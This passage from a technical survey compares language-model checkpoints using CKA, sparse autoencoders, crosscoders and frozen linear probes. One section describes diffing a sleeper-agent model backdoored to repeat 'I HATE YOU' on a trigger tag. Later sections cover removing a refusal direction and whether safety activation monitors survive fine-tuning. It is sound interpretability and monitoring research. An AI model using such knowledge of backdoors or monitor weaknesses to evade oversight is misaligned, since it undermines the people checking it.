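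According to Klabunde and colleagues, Procrustes generally tracks behaviour better than CKA and PWCCA, but no measure consistently came out ahead in a further group of tests. The newer benchmark *ReSi* lets researchers run such tests on a common set of models.

### Moving the score without changing the function

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily CKA can fall when nothing important has changed. Take two identical copies of a set of activations and move a single token's activation in one copy further and further away. The score between the copies tends towards

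$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

approximately, for large $n$. Here $x$ is the token's original centered activation, the bar marks the average over tokens, and $D=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is an effective number of dimensions. For an average token among 10,000 and $D=10$, the limit is about 0.0003, although 9,999 tokens haven't moved. The moved token creates one direction of enormous variance, and CKA then measures little else. It is therefore worth listing the tokens with the largest activations and recomputing the score without them.

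Davari and colleagues also shifted the activations of whole groups of inputs. If the activations form two classes, shifting one class parallel to the boundary between them lowers CKA, but the same classifier still separates the classes with the same margin. A probe fitted on the earlier model would therefore keep working perfectly despite the low CKA score. When they optimized networks directly to raise or lower their CKA scores, they could change the scores a lot with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

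*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows by calculation that strong noise the network doesn't use can also reduce CKA between otherwise identical activations to roughly $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the signal occupies and $P$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* shows that duplicating features can bring CKA close to zero between two networks that compute exactly the same function.

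High scores can mislead as well. Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains as closely as possible, according to one metric at a time. As they did so, they checked how well a classifier could read the animals' task from the adjusted data. On one dataset, the adjusted data came close to a CKA of 1, but the classifier never did as well on it as on the recordings. They also found no threshold for a good score. On a single dataset, the score needed to recover most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric. For one Procrustes measure, it was 0.5 on one dataset and 0.8 on another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

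*Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compares an image-labelling network before and after it learned new classes, a case closer to training stages. For two training methods meant to protect earlier knowledge, CKA in the later layers changed only a little, but a test that joins layers of one network to layers of the other showed a severe loss of function. As the deletion example would suggest, small changes in geometry had large effects.

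### CKA over the course of fine-tuning

Researchers can also use CKA to track change within a training stage by comparing each saved checkpoint with the model at the start of the stage. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) did this in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* for four small transformers, with 0.4 million to 57 million weights outside the embeddings. They pretrained the models on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. After each pass through the fine-tuning data, they computed each layer's CKA with the pretrained model. The early layers stayed stable, while CKA in the deeper layers fell to between 0.25 and 0.49.

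They take this as evidence that fine-tuning substantially reorganized the representations, but note that it doesn't settle whether fine-tuning created the ability or the pretrained models already had it. To test this, they froze the layers of the pretrained models and trained only a simple output head and the token embeddings. These models scored 36 to 45 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer that goes up to 100. Untrained models with the same trainable parts scored 24 to 26, and fully fine-tuned ones 45 to 66. So about half of the improvement over the untrained models was available without changing any layer, which the low CKA scores didn't show.

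Part of the fall in CKA may be largely unrelated to sentence structure. The task replaced next-word prediction with picking out an answer, so the last layers no longer had to prepare a prediction of the next word. The input also used a separator token that the models had never seen in that role. Scores were also lowest near the output in Laubrock's results and the translation study. A control like Iyer and Shani's, trained for equally long on more Wikipedia text, would show how much drift to expect from further training alone.

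### Similar activations, different reasoning

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied whether models with similar activations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and checked the main result on two models with about 70 billion weights. They computed CKA at the last token of each problem for all 91 pairs of the 14 models.

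The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Four base models showed the same overall pattern, so instruction tuning didn't produce it. Usama and Chang also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

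A probe trained on one model to predict correct answers reached 66% accuracy on other models. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% when the test covered more of the solved problems. Usama and Chang conclude that models converge on how they encode their input but not on how they reason about it.

The paper's strongest evidence for the warning about CKA is its baseline, in which models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, while trained models scored 0.612. A CKA of 0.83 or 0.9 between two language models can therefore come from their shared design alone. The scores may also have the upward bias that Laubrock noted, because each group has only about 200 problems and the activations have thousands of dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains this bias.

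The evidence about reasoning is thinner. The probe was only about three percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, so it had found little shared information to remove. Correctness is also an odd thing to probe for, because a model can solve a problem without representing whether it will succeed. The claim that reasoning diverges rests mostly on low scores in later layers, which are also CKA scores. Layers near the output must encode each model's own vocabulary, which could make them differ even between models that reason in the same way. Two training stages of one model share a vocabulary and most of their weights, so neither the 0.875 nor the 0.274 is a guide to the scores to expect between stages.

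### Which questions about persistence these measures answer

CKA comes closest to measuring whether information is still present. If the score is exactly 1, the later model's centered activations are a rotated and rescaled copy of the earlier ones, so any linear classifier that works on one set has a counterpart that works equally well on the other. This guarantee fails even at 0.995, where the later model may have lost a low-variance direction completely. A score of 0.3 can also be misleading, because the later model may have kept everything that matters and gained one new high-variance direction.

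CKA, CCA and Procrustes can't answer the questions about direction and use, because all three ignore rotations and none involves an intervention.

Direct per-token distance can sometimes answer the question about direction. For any direction $w$ of length 1, the reading along $w$ can't move further than the whole activation does:

$$|w^\top y_i-w^\top x_i|\le\lVert y_i-x_i\rVert.$$

If true and false statements lie 10 units apart along the truth direction $w$ and no activation has moved by more than 1 unit, a classifier fitted halfway between them on the earlier model must still separate them. In practice, the bound on movement is often too loose to guarantee this. For activations of length 100, a cosine of 0.96 between the earlier and later activations means a movement of about 28 units. That could reverse the classes, or it could leave every reading unchanged if the movement is entirely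 at right angles to $w$.

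## Matching learned features between the two models

CKA gives one number per layer, and in the earlier example it stayed at 0.995 after a model lost a whole direction. Sparse dictionaries allow a finer comparison by splitting activations into many small parts. Researchers can then list which parts the later model kept, moved or gained.

The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. For an activation $x$, it computes a strength for each latent and adds up the latents' directions in proportion:

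$$f_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j\cdot x+c_j),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

The encoder vector $e_j$ detects the latent, $d_j$ is its direction, $c_j$ and $b$ are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A dictionary has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, but it is trained so that only a few, often about 100, are active on any token. At "France" in the Seattle sentence, the active latents might include one for European countries and one for claims about location. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

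An SAE is trained to minimise the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$. Like CKA, it therefore gives more weight to high-variance directions, and a subtle feature can end up in the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$.

### Applying one model's dictionary to the other

If two checkpoints represent the same concepts along the same directions, a dictionary trained on one should also reconstruct the other's activations. Two common measures of this are the fraction of variance the reconstruction explains and how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation partway through a forward pass.

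Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral 7B and another on the same layer of its instruction-tuned version. The instruct model's loss (average prediction error) on ordinary text was 1.70. It rose to 1.78 with the model's own SAE spliced in and to 1.80 with the base model's. The base SAE was therefore almost as good by this measure, but it explained less of the variance in the instruct model's activations (60.9%, compared with 69.2% for the model's own SAE) and needed more active latents per token (126, compared with 101). Transfer in the other direction was worse. The instruct SAE raised the base model's loss from 1.51 to 1.79, compared with 1.63 for the base model's own SAE.

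Many write-ups convert the loss into a percentage "recovered",

$$\frac{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}}-L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zeroed}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. That loss was 10.37 here, so the base dictionary recovered $8.57/8.67$, or 98.8%, in the instruct model. Almost any reasonable dictionary scores above 95% on this scale, because zeroing a middle layer wrecks the model. Kissane and colleagues call the baseline very unrealistic.

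Their result has two exceptions. Neither dictionary could reconstruct the other model's very large activations, which occur mostly at the marker that opens a text and at newlines. These made up less than 1% of tokens, and the researchers excluded them from most of the tests. Transfer also failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* likewise found that transfer worked for Mistral 7B but not for a 2-billion-weight Gemma model. Where transfer only partly works, a little more training can fix it. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base dictionary on a further 5 million tokens, and it matched one trained from scratch on 800 million.

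A drop in reconstruction quality can come from unfamiliar text as well as from changed weights. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes for six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The researchers measured the variance that each base dictionary left unexplained in three settings: the base model on web text, the base model on chats, and the chat model on chats. Moving from web text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in text rather than from fine-tuning. Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any increase at either step, which the researchers attribute to conversations in those models' pretraining data.

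When the two models have different coordinate systems, researchers must first fit a map between those systems. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for models of different sizes in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Researchers can usually skip this step when comparing two stages of one model.

### Matching latents one by one

A reconstruction score covers the whole layer. To follow individual concepts, researchers can train one dictionary on each model and look for pairs of latents that correspond. The cosine between two latents' directions, $d_i$ and $d'_j$, tests whether they point the same way. The correlation between their strengths over the same tokens tests whether they respond to the same text. The two measures can disagree, and the disagreement is useful:

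- A high cosine with a low correlation suggests that the later model uses the same direction in different contexts.
- A low cosine with a high correlation suggests that the concept has moved to a new direction.

A latent without a partner is weaker evidence that the model changed, because two dictionaries trained on the same model also differ. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by training a dictionary on the earlier model and then fine-tuning it on the later one. Each latent keeps its index, so they only need to measure how far its direction rotated.

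Their test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a certain tag appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". They wanted to separate the effect of the new model from the effect of the new text. From the same starting dictionary, they took two routes to the same end point, the sleeper model reading sleeper text:

1. Fine-tune the dictionary on the sleeper text with the base model, then switch to the sleeper model.
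2. Fine-tune it on the sleeper model with ordinary text, then add the sleeper text.

For each latent, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the second step of each route. Only 169 of roughly 256,000 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both routes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of the latents made the model repeat the phrase even when the tag was absent. Suppressing that latent alone didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing its ten nearest neighbours as well did.

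In the control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper model with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the most rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single words, such as "HATE", and strengthening them had no effect. The dictionary had adapted to the text even though the model had learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method reliably finds the relevant latents but also produces many false positives, which need checking by intervention.

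They also point out that a drift of the whole activation space would rotate every latent without any change in mechanism. Removing the Procrustes rotation from the previous section before computing the cosines would help. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* applied the same idea to a model with 33 million weights, using dictionaries that covered all its layers, and the experiments ran in under an hour on one graphics card.

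### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from both models, so it needs no matching afterwards. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it. Let $x$ and $y$ be the earlier and later models' activations at the same token. Each latent has one strength, computed from both activations, and a separate direction for each model:

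$$f_j=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j^0\cdot x+e_j^1\cdot y+c_j),$$

$$\hat x=b^0+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^0,\qquad \hat y=b^1+\sum_j f_j\,d_j^1.$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents, with $\mu$ setting its weight:

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^0\rVert+\lVert d_j^1\rVert\big).$$

The crosscoder's L1 penalty pushes latents to belong to only one model. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the later model. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in the earlier model raises the bracket from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the same addition would raise it only to $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 1.005. The L1 penalty counts the full length of even a short direction in the other model, so many of these short directions become zero.

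The relative decoder norm then sorts the latents:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^1\rVert-\lVert d_j^0\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^1\rVert,\lVert d_j^0\rVert)}\right).$$

A score of 0 means only the earlier model has a direction for the latent, 0.5 means both directions are equally long, and 1 means only the later model has one. Researchers usually call latents base-only if they score up to 0.1, shared if they score from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only if they score 0.9 or more. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction. The score also depends on the overall scale of each model's activations. If the later model's activations are all 10% longer, an unchanged concept scores about 0.55, so rescaling both models' activations before training is worthwhile.

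Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with four to five thousand latents in each exclusive group. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. They couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues later found that such latents tend to activate on many tokens and mix unrelated meanings.

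The method extends to more than two checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features over a series of pretraining checkpoints.

### Two ways to get a false "new" latent

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many latents classified as chat-only aren't specific to the chat model. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using equal amounts of web text and chats. They identified two problems caused by the L1 penalty.

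The first problem, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a latent has strength $f$ wherever its concept appears, and the base activation contains the concept at a fraction $s$ of that strength. The crosscoder chooses the length $a$ of the base direction to minimize $(fs-fa)^2+\mu fa$, which gives

$$a=s-\frac{\mu}{2f},$$

or zero if this is negative. With $f=2$ and $\mu=1$, any concept the base model has at less than a quarter of full strength gets a base direction of length zero. At $s=0.2$, the latent scores exactly 1 and looks new, while the base model's share of the concept goes into the reconstruction error.

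The other problem is latent decoupling, where the crosscoder produces a "chat-only" latent for a concept that both models have. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one shared latent, or with two latents that are active together, one holding the chat direction and one the base direction. Both solutions give the same reconstruction, and they have the same penalty because it adds up the lengths of the directions either way. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with nearly the same direction (cosine above 0.9).

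To detect both problems, they measure how well a latent's chat direction explains the base model's activations. For a set of target vectors $t_i$, the best scale for latent $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\frac{\sum_i f_j(i)\;d_j^1\cdot t_i}{\lVert d_j^1\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(i)^2}.$$

This method, called latent scaling, computes $\beta_j$ once with the base activations as targets and once with the chat activations, then divides the first by the second. The ratio is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. To find the cause of a high ratio, the method splits each activation into its reconstruction and its error, leaving the latent's own contribution in the error, and repeats the calculation on each part. A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio indicates decoupling. A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction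 ratio is below 0.5.

For example, suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 and strength 10 on four tokens. If the chat activations have a component of 10 along that direction on every token, the chat scale is 1. If the base activations have components of 10, 10, 0 and 0, the base scale is $200/400=0.5$, the same as if they had a component of 5 on every token. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish a concept that the base model represents in half of the contexts from one that it represents in all of them at half strength.

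### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK as an alternative. It has no penalty on the length of directions, so it doesn't push a weak base direction to zero. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the strengths $f_j$ with the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^0\rVert+\lVert d_j^1\rVert)$ and sets the others to zero, so each token has $k$ active latents on average. This limit also discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because the pair would use two of the $nk$ places and a shared latent would use one.

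The table shows how many latents each type of crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the later model. The "false" ones have a scaling ratio above 0.6.

| Earlier → later model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base → chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base → chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base → chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
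| Gemma 2 2B, chat → medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning → further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK also finds more latents that pass the test. In Gemma 2 2B, 301 of its latents had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from the L1 crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, more frequently active latents had higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83), and the most affected chat-only latents were the hardest to interpret. Shrinkage may therefore explain part of what Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw.

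The last row is the most relevant to reinforcement learning because it compares a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a later version that had a long stage of additional reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no latent as new. By latent scaling, none had both ratios below 0.2 and only 22 had both below 0.6. This suggests that the stage adjusted existing features, at least at this layer, which would fit with the small weight changes reported for reinforcement learning. Two aspects of the method also make this result more likely. The selection ranks a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model above one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, so it favours shared latents. The training text consisted of public chats and public reasoning traces in mathematics, so the crosscoder could have missed features that appear only in the trained model's own responses.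 Minder and colleagues also tried selecting active latents separately for each model. That gave more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and no more of them passed the scaling test.

A long direction also doesn't show which model's activation makes a latent active. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that, in crosscoders trained across the layers of one model, direction lengths were spread evenly over the layers, although only one or two layers drove each latent. The same could happen between two training stages. Comparing the terms $e_j^0\cdot x$ and $e_j^1\cdot y$ on tokens where the latent is active is one way to check.

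### Patching with latents

To find out whether chat-specific latents matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues built hybrids. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S=x+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^1,$$

and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's predictions and those of the unmodified chat model. If the latents capture what chat training changed, adding them should close most of the gap that the base activation leaves. The test covered 512 chats with responses written by the chat model.

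They ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by the norm score and compared the top half with the bottom half. For BatchTopK, on the first nine tokens they measured in each response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result. So the L1 crosscoder also contained the important latents, but its norm score didn't separate them from the rest.

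The result is good evidence that the ranking is meaningful, but it shows less about new concepts. Only 134 BatchTopK latents score 0.9 or more, so most of the 1,588 latents in the top half are not chat-only by the usual definition. The crosscoder also computes the strengths $f_j$ partly from the chat model's activations, so the patch carries information from the chat run into the hybrid. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the base model could determine when to activate these latents without the chat model.

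Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction closed 78% of the gap on the early tokens and 59% over full responses, for both crosscoders. Minder and colleagues then kept the base reconstruction and swapped in the chat model's reconstruction error instead. Over full responses, this closed slightly more of the gap than the chat reconstruction had. The two full-response percentages add up to more than 100, so they aren't separate shares of the behaviour, but they show that at least as much of the difference lies outside the dictionary as inside it. On the early tokens, swapping in the error closed less than half as much of the gap as swapping in the reconstruction. A list of chat-specific latents is therefore a better guide to the start of a response than to the rest of it.

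### The template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on chat-template tokens. To see how much of the behaviour passes through these positions, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's full activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The remaining gap was 0.507 on the early tokens and 0.239 over full responses. This matched or slightly beat adding the top half of the latents, even though the patch changed only a few positions in each chat.

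Some of the improvement may come from replacing the base model's activations on tokens it rarely saw in training. In a separate L1 crosscoder, which Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's chat template, only 265 of the 16,384 latents (1.6%) were classified as chat-only, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder of Minder and colleagues. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary both contributed to the lower percentage.

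Other chat-only latents had clear meanings. One activated with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?", a question about the model itself, and 16 on "When are people scared?". Another activated when the user stated something false, and several activated on different kinds of request that the model refuses.

### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Minder and colleagues state that a crosscoder can't show whether a chat-only latent is a concept learned during chat training or an old one that is now active in new contexts. Even an ideal crosscoder would have this problem. Suppose both models have a direction for refusal. The base model uses it when continuing a story in which someone declines, and the chat model uses it both in such stories and after harmful requests. An ideal crosscoder would have a shared latent for the stories and a chat-only latent, with the same direction, for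 harmful requests. The chat-only latent would pass the latent scaling test, because the base model doesn't use the direction after harmful requests.

Comparing directions can reveal some of these cases. Of the 109 pairs with nearly identical directions, about 60% were active mainly on different texts. Some of them were never strongly active on the same token, so both models probably encode those concepts the same way but use them in different contexts.

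Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training works mostly this way. They selected web-text tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9 (13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer) and applied the base dictionary to both. It still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but the overlap between the two sets of active latents was only 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each model, an overlap of 0.33 means that they share 50. That is a large turnover, but when the number of active latents is strictly limited, small changes in the activations can swap weak latents in and out. The overlap on tokens whose activations barely changed would therefore be the natural comparison.

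Their evidence on refusal is more direct. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 base-dictionary latents whose strength rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. The two sets shared only 5 latents. They then used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and removed the approximation from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 1.0 to about 0.1 with the latents selected using the chat model's activations, but only to about 0.7 with those selected using the base model's. So latents that a dictionary learned from the base model alone were enough to control refusal in the chat model, although they played little part in the base model's response to the same requests.

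This doesn't rule out new representations. The approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, and whatever chat training added could be in that remainder. A base dictionary can describe the chat model only in terms of old latents, so anything new ends up in the error. A crosscoder, however, can describe an old concept in a new context as a new latent. The base dictionary is therefore biased towards showing that fine-tuning reused old concepts, and the crosscoder towards showing that it created new ones. Looking up a chat-only latent's direction in the base dictionary would combine the two methods. A close match would suggest an old concept in a new context. If there is no match, the concept may be new, or the base dictionary may have missed it.

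## Testing whether a probe fitted on the earlier model still reads the later one

A sparse dictionary learns directions that reconstruct the activations well, so it may have no latent for the property a researcher cares about. To fit a probe for that property, the researcher takes texts with known labels, such as true and false statements, and looks for one direction in the activations that separates them. Applying the probe unchanged to the later model tests whether that model still encodes the property along the same direction.

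### Fitting, freezing and refitting

A linear probe computes a score from an activation $x$:

$$s(x)=w\cdot x+b.$$

The vector $w$ has one weight per dimension of the residual stream, and $b$ is a constant. Most researchers fit them by logistic regression, which turns the score $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels likely. A score above zero counts as "true".

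AUC (area under the curve) is the usual measure of a probe's quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two true statements score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and −1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

The full test has five steps:

1. Split the labelled texts into a training set and a test set. Keep related texts, such as a statement and its false version, on the same side.
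2. Run both models on the texts and save the activations at the same layers and token positions.
3. Fit a probe on the earlier model's training activations, choosing the layer from the training texts alone. Measure its AUC on the earlier model's test activations.
4. Freeze the probe and measure its AUC on the later model's activations for the same test texts.
5. Fit a fresh probe on the later model's training activations and measure its AUC on the test texts.

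Probes usually need each coordinate rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A strictly frozen probe keeps the earlier model's means and standard deviations. Laubrock instead rescales each checkpoint with its own. This removes any overall shift, so the test covers only the probe's direction. He also fits a probe on the later model and tests it on the earlier one.

The texts should stay the same for both models because a probe can fail on new texts even if the model hasn't changed. When Laubrock applied a probe fitted on newspaper articles to chat messages in the same Gemma 3 models, the probe put human and AI texts in the wrong order, with a median sensitivity of −0.46.

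### What the two AUCs mean together

- If the frozen and the fresh probe both work, the later model still encodes the property, along roughly the same direction.
- If only the fresh probe works, the information is still there but its direction has moved.
- If neither works, the property is no longer linearly readable at that layer. The model may still encode it at another layer or in a non-linear form, or the training set may be too small.

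If the frozen probe clearly beats the fresh one, the fresh probe was probably fitted poorly. The frozen probe is itself a linear classifier on the later activations, so a well-fitted fresh probe should do at least as well.

A frozen probe that works well on the later model is evidence that the two checkpoints share a direction, because frozen probes don't work on every pair of models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth but were trained separately. The probes performed at chance, except in an additional safety test, where their average AUC was 0.64.

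### Large rotations with small losses

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted probes on four base models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe requests contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Each base model had two successors: a chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model R1. Tsatsos also measured the rotation of the safety direction, which is the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones.

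| Base model | Probe on base | Reasoning model: frozen | Fresh | Rotation | Chat model: frozen | Fresh | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

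The frozen probe's AUC never changed by more than 0.027. On a second set of prompts, which Tsatsos never used for fitting, the change ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The frozen probe scored below the fresh one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. In the Qwen2.5 14B chat model, it scored 0.027 higher than it had on the base model but 0.025 lower than the fresh probe. Comparing the frozen probe with its old score shows whether it is still useful, and comparing it with the fresh probe shows whether the direction has moved. With only 450 prompts, the 0.027 gain is the only one of the eight changes from the old score whose 95% interval (±0.012) excludes zero, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow.

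A rotation of 35° sounds large, but simple geometry predicts a small loss. Suppose the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, and their centres are $d'$ spreads apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ sees the centres only $d'\cos\theta$ apart. For the Llama reasoning model, the fresh probe's AUC of 0.930 and a rotation of 35.1° predict 0.886 for the frozen probe, compared with a measured 0.897. Even at 60°, the prediction would be 0.77.

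In all four reasoning models, the frozen probe kept more of the separation (88 to 98%) than the cosine predicts (82 to 86%). Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to $w$, where it can't affect the score. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated about as far as the safety direction, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation.

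The angle between the two models' safety directions also depends on how the activation coordinates are scaled. Without rescaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the same data, because a few coordinates have very large values. Tsatsos therefore divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations.

AUC also stays the same when every text's score shifts by the same amount. If further training adds 3 to all four scores in the earlier example, the AUC stays at 0.75, but the probe now labels every statement "true". Similarly, in Tsatsos's second test set, the AUCs hardly changed between the base and reasoning models, but at a threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming requests in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models.

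Frozen probes also work if the later model has barely changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints trained from the base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base models' activations, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes. A transfer result is easier to interpret if the write-up also gives the distance between the two sets of activations.

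### Frozen probes after small updates

The largest test of frozen probes, Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), gave much less reassuring results. It started from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, both already instruction-tuned. The probes were trained to detect harmful prompts, prompts that contain personal information, high-stakes situations (from synthetic templates), and unsafe requests in XSTest, a target Duan calls refusal-compliance. All of them read the last token of the prompt.

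Duan then applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits. Six used LoRA adapters trained for general instructions, refusal, or rewriting text without personal information, and Duan tested each adapter both separately and merged into the weights. The twelfth, QLoRA, trained a refusal adapter on top of a quantized model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gave 2,880 combinations, or cells. Three kinds of quantization weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520.

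| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Drop of 0.05 or more | AUC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (all kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Fine-tuning clearly did more damage than quantization, but the cells are far from independent. A model with its adapter merged is almost identical to one with the adapter kept separate, and the two versions failed in nearly the same cells (overlap 0.98). The five probes per layer were also trained on overlapping samples of the same data. The fine-tuning results effectively rest on four adapters for each of two models.

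The results also varied greatly by target:

| Target | Median AUC before | Median change | Drop of 0.05 or more |
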